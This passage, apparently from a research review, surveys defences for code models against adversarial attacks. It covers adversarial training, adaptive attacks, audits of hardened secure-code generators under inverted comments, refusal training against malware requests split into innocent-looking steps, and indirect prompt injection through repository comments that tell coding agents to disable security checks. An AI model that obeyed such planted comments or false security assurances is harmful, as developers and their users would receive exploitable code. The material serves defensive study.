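Older experiments on code suggest that training against attacks for longer can help substantially. Yefet and colleagues compared adversarial fine-tuning of a finished code2vec model with adversarial training from the beginning. Without a defence, the model's answer stayed correct under their renaming attack for 6.0% of methods. Fine-tuning raised this to 13.59%, and training from the beginning raised it to 68.80%. Under their attack that inserts dead code, the figures were 22.83% without a defence, 31.07% with fine-tuning and 99.33% with training from the beginning.

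Adversarial training from the beginning also reduced performance on clean code less than fine-tuning did. On clean methods that the original model had labelled correctly, F1 was 94.98 after adversarial training and 85.12 after fine-tuning. The attack follows the gradient of the model it targets, so the robustness results come from attacking each retrained model afresh. But code2vec is a small network, and the two training methods differ in more than the number of times the attack ran.

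CARROT's training method comes closer to repeated rounds. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, it periodically adds newly attacked programs to the training set and improved robustness 5.3-fold on average over several classification tasks. Training based on MHM, another renaming attack, improved it 1.7-fold. Because the two methods used different attacks as well as different schedules, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from repetition.

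EverI, also described in the review, works out which programs an attacker could reach through a given list of edits, then trains on the one that causes the highest loss. This brings training closer to the true maximum in the min-max formula, though only for the listed edits. EverI defended against attacks made of such edits better than standard adversarial training did.

Repeated retraining can eventually stop an attack from working. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes cycles of attack and retraining on general chat models. None of 227,944 attack attempts against one version succeeded on the harmful requests used in training, so the researchers stopped. This is strong evidence that that version resists those attacks on those requests, but a different attack method might still succeed.

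Computation is the main obstacle to doing the same for code generators. *CodeFort* (2024), a study of robust training for such models, left out adversarial training for this reason. An attack that tests each token in a 4,096-token input needs at least 4,096 runs of the model to produce one training example, and a defender would have to repeat this for every input in every round.

Injected comments may be cheaper to train against than renamed identifiers. For each type of flaw, INSEC uses the same string on every program. Jenko and colleagues paid $5.80 or less for each string, so new strings for all 16 flaws would cost less than $93 a round. A defender would probably want many strings for each flaw, but could use each of them in any number of programs. The cost of searching is therefore a weaker reason to stop after one round with comments than with identifiers.

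### Attacks designed around the defence

Rerunning an existing attack is a weaker test than designing a new one against the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, recommends an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Štorek and colleagues reran GCGS on the fine-tuned models without redesigning it, so the 87.42% success rate against CodeT5+ is a minimum. An adaptive attacker might study the training examples and avoid names that resemble them.

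The same study compares a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on test data. In repeated rounds, the attack that supplies the training examples becomes part of the training, so a defender who stops when that attack fails still needs a separate one for the final evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its adaptive attacks bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

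With a mathematical guarantee, defenders would not have to guess what the next attacker will try. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) presents ENBECOME, a defence that also calculates a limit within which no attack can change the model's answer. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, it lowered the average success rate of the MHM, ALERT and CODA attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%. The rate was 27.29% with SPACE, the embedding-based training method discussed earlier.

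The guarantee is narrower. For clone detection, it covered changes to an average of 2.39 identifiers in programs that had 8.20 on average. GCGS changed an average of 4.13 identifiers when it fooled an undefended CodeBERT on that task, so many of its attacks would fall outside the limit. Extending such a guarantee to comments would be difficult because an accurate comment often should change the model's answer.

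## Tests of hardened code generators under reworded prompts and comments

Experiments so far have retrained models that classify, summarise or search code, whereas INSEC attacks models that write it. A direct test of transfer would fine-tune a code generator on one style of injected comment, then attack it with other styles and other attack families. Searches of the research literature found no such test. Munir and colleagues call for defences that change how a model is trained, but the defences they measure only screen its output. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of comments that mislead vulnerability detectors, tests defences that act when the detector runs, without retraining it.

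The nearest evidence comes from generators hardened to write secure code and from generators trained to refuse malicious requests.

### How the hardened generators work

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, from January 2026, audits three hardening methods: SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec.

SVEN, introduced in *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023), steers a code model without changing its weights. A language model stores internal states for each token it processes and uses them to predict the next token. SVEN places a short sequence of artificial states, called a prefix, before the first real token. Training adjusts only the numbers in the prefix, which amount to about 0.1% of the model's size. It produces one prefix for secure code and one for insecure code, and a defender always uses the secure one.

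The training data are 803 pairs of programs from GitHub, each showing a function before and after a programmer fixed a security flaw. In one pair, the fix adds a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which stops text supplied by a user from running as a script on a web page. The part of the loss that separates the two prefixes is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid c)}{P(x_t \mid c) + P(x_t \mid \neg c)}$$

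Here $x_t$ is the program's $t$-th token, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the fix changed and 0 for the rest. $P(x_t \mid c)$ is the token's probability, given the code before it, under the prefix that matches the program's label $c$ (secure or insecure). $P(x_t \mid \neg c)$ is its probability under the other prefix. The loss is small when the call to `markupsafe.escape` is much more probable under the secure prefix than under the insecure one. A second term raises $P(x_t \mid c)$ directly, and a third keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before hardening where $m_t$ is 0. With the secure prefix, CodeGen-2.7B wrote secure code 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1%.

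SafeCoder trains the model itself. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, mixed security examples into instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. Each security example has one instruction and two programs that carry it out. For the instruction to write a function that generates an RSA encryption key, the secure program asks for 2,048 bits and the insecure one for 1,024. The loss on such an example is

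$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\text{sec}}) \;-\; \sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{\text{vul}})\big)$$

where $o^{\text{sec}}$ and $o^{\text{vul}}$ are the secure and insecure programs, and the masks $m$ again pick out the tokens that differ. The first sum rewards the model for writing 2048, and the second penalises it for writing 1024. Across six models, SafeCoder brought the share of secure code to about 90%, roughly 30 points above the same models without it.

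*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a code generator's prompt without changing the generator. A language model first writes a program, and a static analyser counts the flaws. If it finds any, PromSec converts the program into a graph of its structure, and a separate neural network alters the graph to remove the flaws while preserving what the program does. PromSec then turns the graph back into code and asks the language model for a prompt that could have produced it. The process repeats with the new prompt until few or no flaws remain or it reaches a set number of rounds.

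None of these methods trains the generator on attacked inputs. In SafeCoder's pairs, the code varies while the request stays the same, so the model is never trained on a harmful comment paired with the secure code it should still write. The same is true of SVEN's pairs. SVEN's third loss term also preserves the model's original behavior on code that the fix left unchanged. The audit therefore tests whether a general preference for secure code holds when the prompt changes. It can't show whether training on one attack protects against another.

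### Rephrased, inverted and missing comments

The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the comments in each prompt. One rewrite turned them into a student's informal question. Another added reversed security advice, such as "disable input validation" instead of "validate inputs". For SVEN and SafeCoder, they also removed all but one comment and, in a further version, turned that comment into a short question.

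The table gives the percentage of generated programs that counted as secure under each method's own test. The SVEN figures are for CodeGen-2.7B and are rounded where the audit reports only the size of the drop.

| Prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7 | 89.0 | 88 |
| Informal question | about 85 | 86.3 | 90 |
| Inverted comments | about 81 | 80.6 | 95 |
| One comment left | – | 86.8 | – |
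| One comment left, as a question | about 92 | 86.4 | – |

Inverted comments reduced the security of code from SVEN and SafeCoder the most, while removing comments had little effect. Much of the benefit of hardening remained even with inverted comments. Without SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B wrote secure code 59.1% of the time in He and Vechev's tests, so the rate of about 81% with SVEN and inverted comments keeps roughly three fifths of the gain. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not test the model without SVEN on inverted comments.

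With SVEN's insecure prefix, the inverted comments had the opposite effect, raising the share of secure code from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the comments had simply pushed the model towards flaws, this share should have fallen too. An unfamiliar prompt may instead weaken a prefix's influence, whether the prefix steers towards secure or insecure code.

The result for SVEN is worse than its first evaluation suggested. He and Vechev had also varied the comments and code in a prompt, and SVEN wrote secure code 100% of the time. But all of those prompts were versions of one database task that tested for SQL injection, and examples of that flaw make up a quarter of SVEN's training programs. SVEN also improved security less on flaws missing from its training data. It raised the share of secure code by 33 points on the flaws it had trained on, but only from 53.4% to 77.1% on four types it hadn't, and from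 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 others. Testing robustness only on the best-covered flaw was therefore likely to overstate the method's robustness.

### How strong the audit's attacks were

The informal question tests more than a change of tone, because GPT-4o was instructed to write a request that would lead to the security flaw. A rewording that didn't steer the model towards the flaw might do less damage.

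The inverted comments, however, could be weaker than a real attack. In the audit's printed example, the comment tells the model to skip checking the source of some data, then adds that doing so is a serious security risk. An attacker would leave out the warning. The researchers also didn't search for the wording that worked best on the target, whereas INSEC does. Jenko and colleagues list no model hardened with SVEN or SafeCoder among INSEC's targets. How well either method withstands an optimised attack string is unknown, and the drops in the table are best read as minimum losses.

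PromSec's scores rose under every attack, reaching up to 98% with dead code. The researchers suggest that harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair. They also warn that the scores come from a single static analyser, Bandit, and that a program can satisfy an analyser without working. PromSec keeps revising its code until an analyser reports few problems, so a high analyser score shows little more than that PromSec met its own stopping condition.

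One test of PromSec is supposed to inject hints that encourage insecure practices, but GPT-4o was instructed to find and label every vulnerability in the code. One resulting comment reads "SQL Injection vulnerability here!" Such labels help a repair tool, so PromSec's rise from 88% to 94% on this test is weak evidence of how it handles malicious comments. PromSec may also discard comments, because the syntax trees it can use to represent programs normally leave them out. If so, its resistance to comments would come from deleting them and would have the same drawbacks as the comment filters discussed earlier.

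### Programs that are both secure and working

The researchers ran all three methods on the CodeSecEval benchmark to catch programs that look secure only because they are broken. Its unit tests check both that a program works and that it avoids a particular flaw. The researchers used 67 Python completion tasks, expected ten outputs for each, and counted missing outputs as failures.

| Result | Original prompt | Inverted comments | Informal question |
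|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN: secure and working | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SVEN: no output | 20.6% | 37.0% | 44.5% |
| SafeCoder: secure and working | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder: no output | 26.6% | 22.2% | 54.3% |
| PromSec: secure and working | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| PromSec: no output | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are very low even without an attack. PromSec always produced a program, but 60.0% of its programs failed to run properly on the original prompts, 70.8% with inverted comments and 76.0% with informal questions. CodeQL, the static analyser that Jenko and colleagues also used, passed at least 98.5% of PromSec's programs in all three conditions. In one case, PromSec produced a sound 2,048-bit key even though the input included a comment with an instruction to skip strong encryption. The program still failed its tests because PromSec wrote a script that printed the key instead of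 defining a function called `create_private_key`, as the task required.

The low rates don't show that the attacks undid the security training. Missing outputs account for the whole fall in SVEN's CodeQL score. Among the programs SVEN produced, CodeQL passed 84% with the original prompts, 97% with inverted comments and 89% with informal questions. For SafeCoder, the figures were 88%, 92% and 82%. By this measure, the inverted comments did not make the generated code less secure, although some of the programs passed only because they were broken.

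Some of the failures probably come from lost information. In one task, the model must write a function, `confirmAuth`, that reads a login token from a web request. The original description explains how to decode the token and gives example inputs and outputs. In the printed attack, comments about skipping security checks replace that description, so the prompt no longer explains what the function should do. A developer's real file would usually contain both the description and the attacker's comment.

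In the same task, SafeCoder used Python's `pickle` module to load data from the request, both with the original prompt and with the inverted comments. `pickle` can run commands hidden in the data it loads, but CodeQL reported no flaw in either program. Comparing the attacked output with the unattacked output shows that the attack removed some surrounding checks from code that was already unsafe.

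The audit's main finding is that only 3% to 17% of outputs are both secure and working under attack. That range comes from a "consensus" score, which is meant to count a program only if it passes CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o judge, and the unit tests. Such a score can't exceed the share of programs that pass the unit tests, yet it does for every method in every condition. With inverted comments, for example, SafeCoder's consensus score is 9.4% and its unit-test score is 2.8%. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus scores are within 0.1 points of the scores from GPT-4o alone, so the calculation seems to have left out the unit tests. The unit-test results in the table are more credible, since their categories add up to the number of programs produced.

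Even these results are based on few successes. SafeCoder's change from 3.0% to 2.8% is a difference of about one program out of 670. SVEN's drop from 5.8% to 1.3%, or from about 39 programs to 9, is larger, but ten outputs for the same task are not independent tests.

The experiment also has no unhardened version of each model for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of hardening from the limits of the underlying generators, which are old and weak. CodeGen-2.7B solved only 14.0% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt before any hardening. The audit concludes that the methods match surface patterns and do not reason about security. The results fit that explanation, but a model that understood security well and programmed poorly could produce many of the same failures.

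### Training models to refuse malicious requests

A different kind of training teaches code models to refuse requests for malware. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, used it against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. A user who wants a program that deletes someone's files might first ask for code that lists the folders in a directory, and then for code that deletes directories. The model can recognize the harm only by considering the requests together.

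Zhou and colleagues built their dataset from 13 categories of malware, such as ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). A language model wrote direct requests in each category, disguised some with 17 known jailbreak strategies, and broke others into conversations of up to five steps. The researchers then fine-tuned nine open models on 10,084 of these examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

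The training data excluded one category, logic bombs, which are malicious code that stays dormant until an event such as a particular date. After training, the nine models' average refusal rate rose from 27.5% to 55.2% on new prompts from the mixed test set and from 17.1% to 40.0% on logic bombs, so most of the improvement carried over to the excluded category. The largest gain on either set was 37 points, for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on the mixed set, though the paper's text gives the maximum as 36%. Scores on ordinary programming tasks changed little.

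Logic bombs were a new subject, but the same language model wrote these prompts, using the same instructions and jailbreak strategies as for the training set. Of the four meanings of transfer, this test is closest to transfer to a new target flaw. It doesn't show that training on one jailbreak strategy protects against another, because the training set included every strategy tested.

Zhou and colleagues did not select the stored prompts for their success against the original models, which avoids a problem in Duan's experiment. But they also did not adapt the conversations to the retrained models' replies. An attacker who is refused can rephrase the last step or try another approach, and the test does not measure how often that would work.

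### How different the outside datasets were

Zhou and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on four public datasets. The figures below are the percentages of requests refused, averaged across the nine models.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 29.8% | 51.6% |
| MaliciousGPT | 58.5% | 83.7% |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| AdvBench | 98.4% | 100% |

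The paper's reported average gains are higher than its individual results support. On MaliciousGPT, for example, it reports an average gain of 32.4 points, but the individual results average 25.2. All four reported averages match the total gain divided by seven, although the table lists nine models. The corrected gains are still considerable, and they are better evidence of transfer than the logic bomb results because other researchers wrote the prompts.

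However, the outside prompts were mostly easier than the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues describe most existing datasets as simple requests built from templates, such as an instruction to generate a Python program followed by the name of an attack. All four outside datasets consist of single requests, and three contain a few dozen coding prompts at most. The training set included both direct and disguised requests for malware, so the models had already been trained on the basic task. Scores on AdvBench could hardly improve, because five of the nine models already refused everything in it, as did a sixth from another family.

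RMCBench is the largest of the four and left the most room for improvement. After fine-tuning, the models still failed to refuse nearly half of its requests. The results support transfer between differently worded requests for malware, but they don't cover requests for useful software with a hidden flaw.

### Why refusing differs from discounting a comment

Every malicious request in this training calls for roughly the same response, a refusal, so examples from different categories can reinforce one another. With an injected comment, however, the right response depends on the code being written. For a database query, the model should keep the user's input separate from the command; for a password, it should choose a strong hashing method. Learning one of these responses may not help with the others.

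A request for ransomware reveals a harmful purpose in almost any wording but, as Munir and colleagues point out, an insecure completion looks like ordinary code and offers no comparable trigger for refusal. Refusal can also be harder to teach when a harmful request is written as unfinished code. In *CodeMimicry* (2026), fine-tuning on 500 such attacks lowered their success rate on new harmful requests only from 90% to 62%.

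A test of refusals would also penalize a model for finishing the task securely, which is the best response to a planted comment. Refusal is right when a user asks for malware, because that user is the attacker. But when an attacker plants a comment in a shared project, the user is a developer with a legitimate task, and a model that refused whenever it found a suspicious comment would let the attacker block that developer's work.

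To respond this way, a model needs some way to tell which text to trust. Munir and colleagues divide a model's input into $D$, text the developer wrote, and $U$, text from elsewhere. The model generates its completion from $D$ and $U$ together, and nothing in the input reliably marks where one ends and the other begins. Munir and colleagues recommend adapting methods that teach chat models to prioritize trusted instructions and treat other text as data. StruQ, for example, retrains a model to receive instructions and data through separate channels.

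A coding tool could label each file's source and use such a method to stop a model from obeying a comment like "disable input validation" in someone else's code. False assurances like "this input has already been validated" would remain a problem because they contain no instruction for the model to ignore. A model that treats such a comment purely as data still has to decide whether it is true.

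## What hardening costs in working code

The audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec had no unhardened models for comparison, so it could not show how much the hardening itself had reduced the amount of working code. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a simpler kind of hardening in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They fine-tuned code models on programming tasks with typos, synonyms and rephrasings in the description, and fine-tuned other copies on the unaltered tasks.

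### Training on altered task descriptions

The experiment used five small models: two sizes of StarCoderBase, CodeGen-2B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and CodeLlama-7B. The researchers ran CodeLlama-7B at two numerical precisions, for six configurations in total. The training data were 30,087 programming instructions with answers, taken from the ordinary coding part of SafeCoder's training set.

Liu and colleagues altered the English of these instructions in nine ways. Three changed characters (typos, swapped letters, changed case), three changed words (added synonyms, substituted synonyms, different word endings), and three changed whole sentences (translation into another language and back, past tense, future tense). They built 32 altered training sets, varying the kind of alteration, the share of altered examples and the total size. With the unaltered set, that gave 33 fine-tuned versions of each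 configuration, or 198 models. They tested the models on 161 HumanEval problems and 427 MBPP problems, each with and without alterations.

The main measure was relative degradation (RD), the share of a model's normal performance that it loses when the prompts are altered:

$$\mathrm{RD} = \frac{\text{pass@1}_{\text{unaltered}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{pass@1}_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

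Relative degradation equals the attack success rate if no alteration ever turns a failure into a success. After ordinary fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B solved 35.4% of HumanEval problems with the original prompts and 25.4% with altered prompts, a relative degradation of 28.2% (10.0/35.4). After fine-tuning on altered instructions, it solved 33.0% with the original prompts and 29.3% with altered prompts, a relative degradation of 11.2% (3.7/33.0).

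| HumanEval | Unaltered prompts | Altered prompts | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, original | 28.7% | 3.2% | 88.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.4% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, altered fine-tuning | 33.0% | 29.3% | 11.2% |
| Average of six, original | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Average of six, ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Average of six, altered fine-tuning | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

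Liu and colleagues conclude that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, altered training usually lowers relative degradation by 4% to 6% and pass@1 by 1% to 3%. In the averages above, the differences are 4.6 percentage points for relative degradation and 1.0 for pass@1.

Most of the improvement over the original models came from fine-tuning of any kind. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 65 of the 70 points by which average relative degradation fell. One likely reason is that the original models had learned to continue code but not to follow written instructions, and 30,000 examples of instructions taught them to follow instructions even when the wording was odd. Duan's experiment did not include ordinary fine-tuning as a control, and here that control changes the conclusion.

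Altered training raised the average share of altered problems solved by only half a percentage point, and that increase came entirely from the two CodeLlama configurations. The other four solved slightly fewer altered problems on average after altered training (24.7%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (25.3%). DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, lost 1.5 points on unaltered prompts and 2.8 on altered ones. With 161 problems, one point is fewer than two problems, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Across the six configurations, the difference in relative degradation on the mixed test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

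### When lower degradation means fewer solved problems

Like the attack success rate, relative degradation can fall even when a model solves fewer altered problems, as happened with StarCoderBase-1B. For this model, Liu and colleagues also report how training on each level of alteration affected results on the others. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval.

| Fine-tuned on | Unaltered | Characters altered | Words altered | Sentences altered |
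|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered instructions | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Altered characters | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Altered words | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Altered sentences | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three mixed | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Training on altered words cut relative degradation on altered words from 13.6% to 3.5%, but the model solved fewer of those problems than after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.5% compared with 18.4%. Its degradation was low because its performance on unaltered prompts had dropped by more than four points. A developer would have been better off with the ordinarily fine-tuned model on every column except altered characters, where the two were almost equal.

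The same table provides a small test of transfer. Training on altered sentences helped slightly with altered characters, while training on altered characters made the model worse at the other two. Training on the mixture worked best for altered characters but lowered the score on unaltered prompts by about one point. Results from one 1-billion-parameter model are too little evidence for a general rule, and the experiment is much better evidence about how much hardening reduces the model's ability to write working code than about transfer.

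### How much altered data to use

Liu and colleagues varied the share of altered examples from 0% to 100% and found the best balance between 50% and 70%. At 70%, CodeLlama-7B's relative degradation was about 20 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Pass@1 on unaltered prompts fell by less than five points over the whole range. The 50% to 70% range is a rough guide, because neither measure changed steadily with the share and the results depended partly on which altered examples were randomly sampled.

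The researchers then fixed the share at 60% and changed the size of the training set. Doubling it to about 60,000 examples cut relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six configurations, with little change in performance on unaltered prompts. Tripling it usually brought no further gain. Shrinking it to half or a quarter of its original size lowered performance on unaltered prompts by 15% to 25% and raised relative degradation by 20% to 40%. The researchers did not train on small sets of unaltered examples for comparison, so these losses may come from too little fine-tuning of any kind.

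The experiment made random alterations instead of searching for the most damaging typo or synonym, as INSEC searches for the most damaging comment. It therefore measures how much a milder treatment than adversarial training reduces a model's ability to write working code. It also altered only the task description, did not measure security, and focused on Python. Preliminary tests on Java and C++ showed notable drops in performance.

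### The same price can buy very different protection

*CodeFort* also measures how hardening affects a model's ability to write working code, with more kinds of alteration and a harsher test. Its researchers fine-tuned CodeGen models on code with reworded comments and docstrings (quoted descriptions at the top of Python functions), changed function names, renamed variables, dead code and odd formatting. They then scored each model by its worst result across ten altered versions of each problem.

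Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, robust training lowered CodeGen-6B's average pass@1 on unaltered problems from 47.3% to 45.5% and raised its worst-of-ten score from 20.2% to 29.6%. On unaltered problems, CodeGen-2B lost 1.3 points and the 350-million-parameter version gained 1.0.

The gains behind this average differ greatly between families. CodeGen-6B's worst-of-ten score rose from 2.6% to 27.7% on changes to code syntax, such as renamed variables, but only from 20.2% to 23.1% on reworded docstrings and comments. In both cases, the score on the unaltered problems fell by about two points. Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought most of the available improvement on wording, as it did for Liu and colleagues, but almost none on syntax. Training against reworded text should therefore bring a smaller gain in robustness for roughly the same loss on unaltered problems.

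A generator trained on files full of typos and dead code could learn to write them. *CodeFort* avoids this by leaving the artificial tokens out of the loss, so the model processes them without learning to produce them. On the smallest CodeGen, this raised the worst-of-ten score from 10.6% to 11.1%, but pass@1 on unaltered problems fell from 24.1% to 23.8%. A defender who trained on INSEC strings could do the same by computing the loss only on the code that follows the comment.

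### Secure code that does not work

Hardening for security can also seem to break less code than it does, because broken programs can pass security checks, as they did in the audit. If researchers measure security on one set of tasks and working code on another, a model can do well on both while writing broken programs for the security tasks.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with SVEN. SVEN's own security rate is the share of programs that are secure after removing duplicates and programs that don't compile. Suppose a model writes the same insecure program nine times and one secure program. Removing duplicates leaves one program of each kind, so the rate is 50%, although a developer would get a secure program only one time in ten.

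Fu and colleagues replaced this with a joint score, which they call secure-pass@1. For each task, they generate $n$ programs and count the number $s$ that are secure and pass the unit tests. The score is the average of $s/n$ over all tasks. If $c$ programs pass the unit tests, then

$$\frac{s}{n} = \frac{c}{n}\times\frac{s}{c}$$

so the joint score for a task is the share of programs that work, multiplied by the share of working programs that are secure. Hardening can raise the second factor while lowering the first.

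On 91 tasks covering 34 types of flaw, SVEN raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 53.7% to 71.9%, but pass@1 fell from 49.9% to 43.0%. The joint score for security and correctness rose by only 3 points, from 26.1% to 29.1%.

On some tasks, SVEN produced fewer programs that were both secure and working than the original model did. When asked for a web page that greets a user by name, it raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100%, but the share of programs that were both secure and working fell from 18% to 4%. On a task that deletes an email address from a database, the joint score fell by 74 points. In one output, SVEN correctly avoided pasting the user's input into the database command but left the command unfinished. On another task it wrote nothing but comments. Of the 33 tasks on flaws that SVEN had trained on, 11 had a lower joint score after hardening even though their security rate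 was the same or higher.

A defence can lower pass@1 and still increase the share of programs that are both working and secure. Fu and colleagues' own method, constrained decoding, makes the model include certain phrases as it writes, such as the name of a safe function, and avoid others. With the same sampling method, it lowered CodeLlama-34B's pass@1 from 81.7% to 69.8% but raised the joint score from 49.0% to 60.9%. Many of the working programs it lost would have been insecure. The method requires someone to specify suitable phrases for each task.

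Later work has adopted these measures, and *SEEK* (2026) calls them standard. Using them still changes the ranking of defences. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on six models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 families. The table shows the results, averaged over the six models, for 17 tasks involving types of flaw that the training data covered.

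| Method | Security rate | Pass@1 | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 71.9% | 86.4% | 61.6% |
| SVEN | 82.9% | 80.9% | 66.1% |
| SafeCoder | 87.4% | 82.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepGuard | 90.1% | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| SecVecCoder | 87.1% | 88.6% | 78.9% |

DeepGuard, which adds trained security modules that guide the model as it writes, has the highest security rate but the third-highest joint score, which is the share of programs that are both secure and working. With DeepGuard, 99.2% of StarCoder2-3B's programs counted as secure, but pass@1 fell from 89.4% without hardening to 60.0%, and the joint score fell from 61.2% to 59.5%. The loss was larger on 12 tasks covering four other types of flaw, where the joint score averaged 43.4% over the six models with DeepGuard, compared with 51.6% without hardening.

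Hardening does not have to reduce working code, as Wang and colleagues show with their method, SecVecCoder. They fine-tune one copy of a model to prefer secure programs and another to prefer insecure ones. They then add the first copy's weight changes to the original weights and subtract one and a half times the second's. Average pass@1 rose by about two points. However, they seem to have chosen the factor of one and a half by comparing scores on the same 17 tasks used to measure this gain, which favours their method. Stronger settings produced less functional code.

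None of these methods trains on attacked inputs, so the figures don't show how much adversarial training reduces the share of code that works. They do show how to measure it. A defender who trains a model to write secure code despite malicious comments should run unit tests and security checks on the same outputs, with and without the attack.

### Costs in other experiments

Several of the small models discussed earlier lost little or no accuracy on clean code after retraining, though the code-search model trained only on attacks became useless. A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to what a generator would lose, because choosing between two labels requires little of the ability a model needs to write a program.

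Zhou and colleagues measured the coding ability of the nine models they trained to refuse requests for malware. They averaged pass@1 over HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which test solutions more thoroughly than the original HumanEval and MBPP. Eight models lost between 0.5 and 3.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.3. On average, the nine models lost 0.9 points. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, lost the most, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.8.

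These losses may understate how much learning to refuse hurt the models' coding. Half of the training examples were ordinary coding tasks, and the baseline models had received no fine-tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning alone raised average pass@1 by nearly five points. If the coding tasks helped Zhou's models in the same way, a copy trained on those tasks without the refusals might have scored higher than both the baseline and the refusal-trained version.

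Neither HumanEval+ nor MBPP+ includes harmless requests that look suspicious, so a model could refuse such requests without losing points. For example, a system administrator may need a script that deletes old directories, but deleting them is also a step in Zhou's example of a disguised attack.

### Measuring whether a model still follows comments

A model could also learn to ignore developers' comments without its benchmark scores falling. HumanEval states each task in a docstring, and MBPP states it in a short description. Success on either depends very little on the brief comments that developers scatter through a file, the kind INSEC imitates. Training against INSEC strings could teach a model to follow docstrings and ignore everything after a `#`. Its pass@1 would stay the same, but in daily use ignoring comments would do much of the same harm as deleting them.

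The simplest way to detect this is to run the same tasks with and without their honest comments:

$$B = P(\text{pass}\mid \text{honest comment}) - P(\text{pass}\mid \text{comment removed})$$

$B$ is the model's benefit from comments, which was about 7.7 points for the bug-fixing model described earlier. A fall in $B$ after hardening is a loss only if the first term has dropped, because the model has then stopped using information it used before. If the second term has risen instead, the model has become better at working without comments.

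Pairs of contradictory comments give a more sensitive test. Take this function:

```
def arrange(orders):
    # newest first
    return
```

A second version says "oldest first", and each version has its own unit tests. The model scores a point only if it gets both right. Suppose a model ignores the comment, sorting the newest orders first with probability $p$ and the oldest first otherwise. If it answers each version once, it gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. A model that follows comments could score close to 100%. Each pair should come with two reference solutions, one for each comment, to confirm that the tests can tell the solutions apart. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses a benchmark with a similar safeguard, in which every task has one reference solution that merely works and one that is also secure.

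*CodeFort* calls an edit context-sensitive if the correct completion has to change along with the prompt. Its examples include renamed variables, but replacing "newest" with "oldest" also changes the correct completion. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* changes comments while keeping the task and its tests fixed, so it measures resistance to those changes. Tests that measure whether a model follows comments have to change with the comments. A defender needs both measurements, and should compare the hardened model with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on clean data.

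The hardest cases are honest comments about security. A developer might write "the template escapes this value" above a line that sends a customer's name to a web page. Escaping replaces characters that a browser could read as commands. If the comment is true and the model escapes the name again, the page shows `Tom & Jerry` as `Tom &amp; Jerry`. If the comment is false and the model trusts it, an attacker can put a working script in the name field. An evaluator could place the same comment in two versions of a project, only one of which has a template that escapes values, and let the model inspect the template in both. The model would pass only if it left the name alone where the template escapes it and escaped the name where the template doesn't.

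## Evidence from deployed assistants and code reviewers

To fix a bug, a coding agent may read the bug report, a library's documentation and comments in files that strangers wrote. Any of these can contain text meant to redirect the agent. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that plants malicious instructions in outside data that a model later retrieves and processes. In direct prompt injection, the user enters the malicious text.

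A comment in a shared repository that tells an agent to switch off a security check is a clear case of indirect prompt injection. A comment that gives a false assurance is a less clear case because it contains no instruction. INSEC's strings can also fall outside the definition because a malicious plug-in may add them to the developer's own request.

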